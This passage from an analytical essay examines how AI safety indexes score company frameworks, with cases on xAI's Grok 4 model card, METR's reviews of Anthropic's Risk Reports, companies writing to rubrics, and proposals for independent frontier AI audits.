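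### Cases where text and practice came apart

#### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. On the day of release, a reader could establish that xAI hadn't published the results, but not whether it had tested the model. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, wrote on X that the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities. Without the results, outsiders had to take his word for it.

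xAI's model card is dated August 20, six weeks after the model's release. An analyst collecting documents in July would have reported every item on a model card checklist as missing. By September, many of those gaps would have closed, even if xAI had done no further testing. The delay would still be a failing, because people were using the model before xAI published the results.

xAI's removal of the UK AI Security Institute's findings from the card had the opposite effect. Someone who read only the edited card could have concluded that the institute had played no part in testing the model.

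#### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and lack of detailed answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, much as a coder might treat missing text in a document as proof that a practice doesn't exist.

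METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The report's argument would have deserved a low score, but it would have been wrong to infer from that score that the model was dangerous.

The August report had the opposite problem, since its public wording was more reassuring than the evidence behind it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised the public version, in which Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Doubling matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

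Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

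METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. A coder checking whether Anthropic discloses how much AI speeds up its research would have found a clear, numerical statement and probably given it a high score. The statement left out how unsure Anthropic was about its estimate and how close that estimate was to the threshold.

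METR also published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. This estimate is for a later date than Anthropic's August claim and measures how fast models improve rather than how much AI speeds up the research, so it can't settle whether that claim was wrong when Anthropic wrote it.

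Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to a parliamentary committee on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

#### Meta's whistleblowing policy

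The Future of Life Institute rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but reports that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. A codebook that scores companies on whether they have a whistleblower procedure would give Meta credit, but an employee deciding whether to speak up would probably care more about the agreement.

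### Why indexes disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gives them 5% and 20%, respectively. Their rankings differ partly because SaferAI's one-point gap is so small that a different judgment on a single criterion could reverse it. The rest of the difference comes mainly from scope, since AI Lab Watch also scores safety research and model cards.

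A rough calculation shows how much the scope must matter. Suppose AI Lab Watch gave Meta's framework the same 21% as SaferAI did, and frameworks made up a share *w* of its total score. The framework alone would then contribute 21*w* points, so Meta's total could be as low as 5% only if *w* were below 5/21, or about 24%. At a *w* of 10%, Meta would have to average about 3% on everything else and Google DeepMind 20%. If frameworks count for more than 24%, AI Lab Watch must also have given Meta's framework a lower score than SaferAI did.

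The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which also covers more than frameworks, puts Google DeepMind ahead too. Its grades by area show where the lead comes from.

| Area | Google DeepMind | Meta | Grade steps between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | C | C− | 1 |
| Governance and accountability | C− | D+ | 1 |
| Existential safety | D | F | 2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | 3 |
| Information sharing | B− | D+ | 4 |
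| Current harms | C | D− | 4 |

The two companies score close together on frameworks, as they do in SaferAI's ratings, but far apart in most other areas, so the indexes disagree less than their rankings suggest. A customer can use the framework score to see what Meta has promised, but would learn more about how its models behave from other areas.

Even agreement between indexes is weak evidence about practice. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and they rank nine of the ten pairs of companies in the same order. Two random rankings would agree that well only about 4% of the time, so the indexes are almost certainly measuring something in common, but that could be how much a company publishes. Some of the agreement also comes from indicators for safety frameworks that the two indexes share.

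A better test is to compare framework scores with evidence that the company didn't write itself. The area on current harms partly allows this, because it includes outside tests of model behaviour, as well as matters such as privacy and watermarks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, both get a C− there, while Meta and xAI, which have published one, get a D− and an F. These grades don't make frameworks worthless, since frameworks address catastrophes rather than everyday harms, but they do suggest that publishing one is a poor guide to how well a company handles other kinds of safety.

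### Writing to the rubric

Once companies know the indicators, they can write sentences to satisfy them. A framework that never mentions internal auditors scores 0% on that item. Adding "our internal audit function periodically reviews compliance with this framework" might raise the item's score to 25%, whether or not the auditors do anything new. If SaferAI's 65 criteria counted equally, ten such sentences, each for a different criterion, would add almost four percentage points to the overall score, a large gain when the median is 18%.

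Publishing an indicator also changes how strongly a policy's mention or omission of a practice counts as evidence of whether the company has it. In the following invented example, half of all companies have the practice.

| | Before companies know the indicator | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the practice that mention it | 50% | 95% |
| Companies without the practice that claim it | 5% | 50% |
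| Chance that a company mentioning it has it | 91% | 66% |
| Chance that a silent company has it | 34% | 9% |

As a rubric becomes better known, companies that have a practice it covers become almost certain to mention it, so an omission becomes stronger evidence that the practice is missing. But a mention becomes weaker evidence that the practice exists, because many companies without it also claim it.

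A sentence written only to raise a policy's score can still affect practice later. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the sentence about auditors could lead a developer to hire some. That is less likely if the sentence contains "may" or "as appropriate".

#### Do scores change anything?

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index provides fairly direct evidence that scoring changes the text companies publish, because some of them released new information after researchers sent them their provisional scores.

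Detailed reviews can have a similar effect. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version it received on March 3. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. It also reviewed the February Risk Report and expected changes to it afterward. This is quite different from publishing a grade, because METR had access to unpublished material and could discuss particular errors with Anthropic.

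Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, and the Institute praises Meta's more detailed framework. But Meta published that framework as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so the law may explain the added detail better than the index's grades do.

Evidence that scores change practice is much weaker. The July index, the Institute's fourth, reports that the leading companies had meanwhile weakened their promises to pause. xAI also updated its framework but fell from fourth to seventh place, and the reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team there.

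Researchers could measure the effect of scores by publishing the results for a random half of their criteria and keeping the other half private for a year. Suppose the average rose from 18% to 30% on the published criteria and from 18% to 26% on the private ones. The law and other outside influences would account for about eight points, and publication for about four. The experiment would still measure only changes in text, so researchers would need inside information to find out whether practice had changed. Companies also couldn't use the private criteria as guidance during that year.

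### Checks that go beyond the text

The simplest check is to ask the company. The Future of Life Institute sent companies a survey with 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing and the rest about outside testing, internal use of AI, and safety practices and teams. A survey can reveal practices that a company has never written about, but the answers are still the company's own account.

Five of the nine companies replied to the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They also took the first five places in the ranking. More careful companies may be more willing to reply, but replying also gives the reviewers more evidence to credit, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai finished only 0.01 grade points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't reply, so their order could easily depend on whether they replied.

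Interviews let an outsider ask follow-up questions. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. No policy document would contain that detail. But staff can misjudge what they see. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Brinsa adds that an experiment that is quicker to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

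Whistleblowers can reveal that a company has broken a promise, which is the hardest thing to learn from its own documents. But a lack of complaints is only weak evidence of good conduct if the company punishes or forbids criticism, for example by enforcing non-disparagement agreements.

#### Reviews with internal access

Someone with internal access can, in principle, tell all four combinations of text and practice apart, but how much the public learns depends on the terms of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the METR team had only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the team didn't change its conclusions.

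METR's study of research acceleration went much deeper. Between August 12 and October 29, METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff, according to Brinsa. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

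METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than an unmarked omission because readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside companies. Apart from those it noted, METR found no redactions that were important to its conclusions. But the report covered a different subject, which may have involved fewer commercial secrets.

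Anthropic says it redacted the details because they are commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, replied the same day that this is a reason not to publish the material, but not to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for the unredacted report by December 11. He is right about the stated reason, since competitors wouldn't see the report unless it leaked.

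#### A proposal for regular audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose making this kind of access routine. Independent auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They could inspect models, training processes, governance records and how computing power is allocated, and interview staff. The public might see only a summary, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report.

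The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems | The best current practice as of January 2026, and the proposed minimum |
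| 2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's November study has some features of level 2, since METR saw much internal data and did its own calculations. But it covered one question rather than the company's risks as a whole. At either level, an auditor could still miss a practice the company deliberately concealed.

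Audit findings can also go out of date quickly. METR's review of the August report covered the models Anthropic had on July 15 but appeared 16 weeks later. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They also propose reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

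An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The proposal therefore includes disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from choosing an auditor for its leniency, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and research into other ways of paying auditors. An outside body would oversee the auditors, as one oversees financial auditors in the United States. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and SaferAI, organisations that might carry out the audits it proposes.

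Companies could also learn to satisfy auditors without becoming safer, and Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has selected. This makes audits harder to game, because a company can't prepare for every question an auditor might ask.

Even a good auditor needs a clear text to check the company against. If a framework commits a company to "halt further development" at a certain level, an auditor can look for evidence that work stopped. But if the company writes only that it "may consider" a pause, the auditor will find that it complied whether or not it paused.
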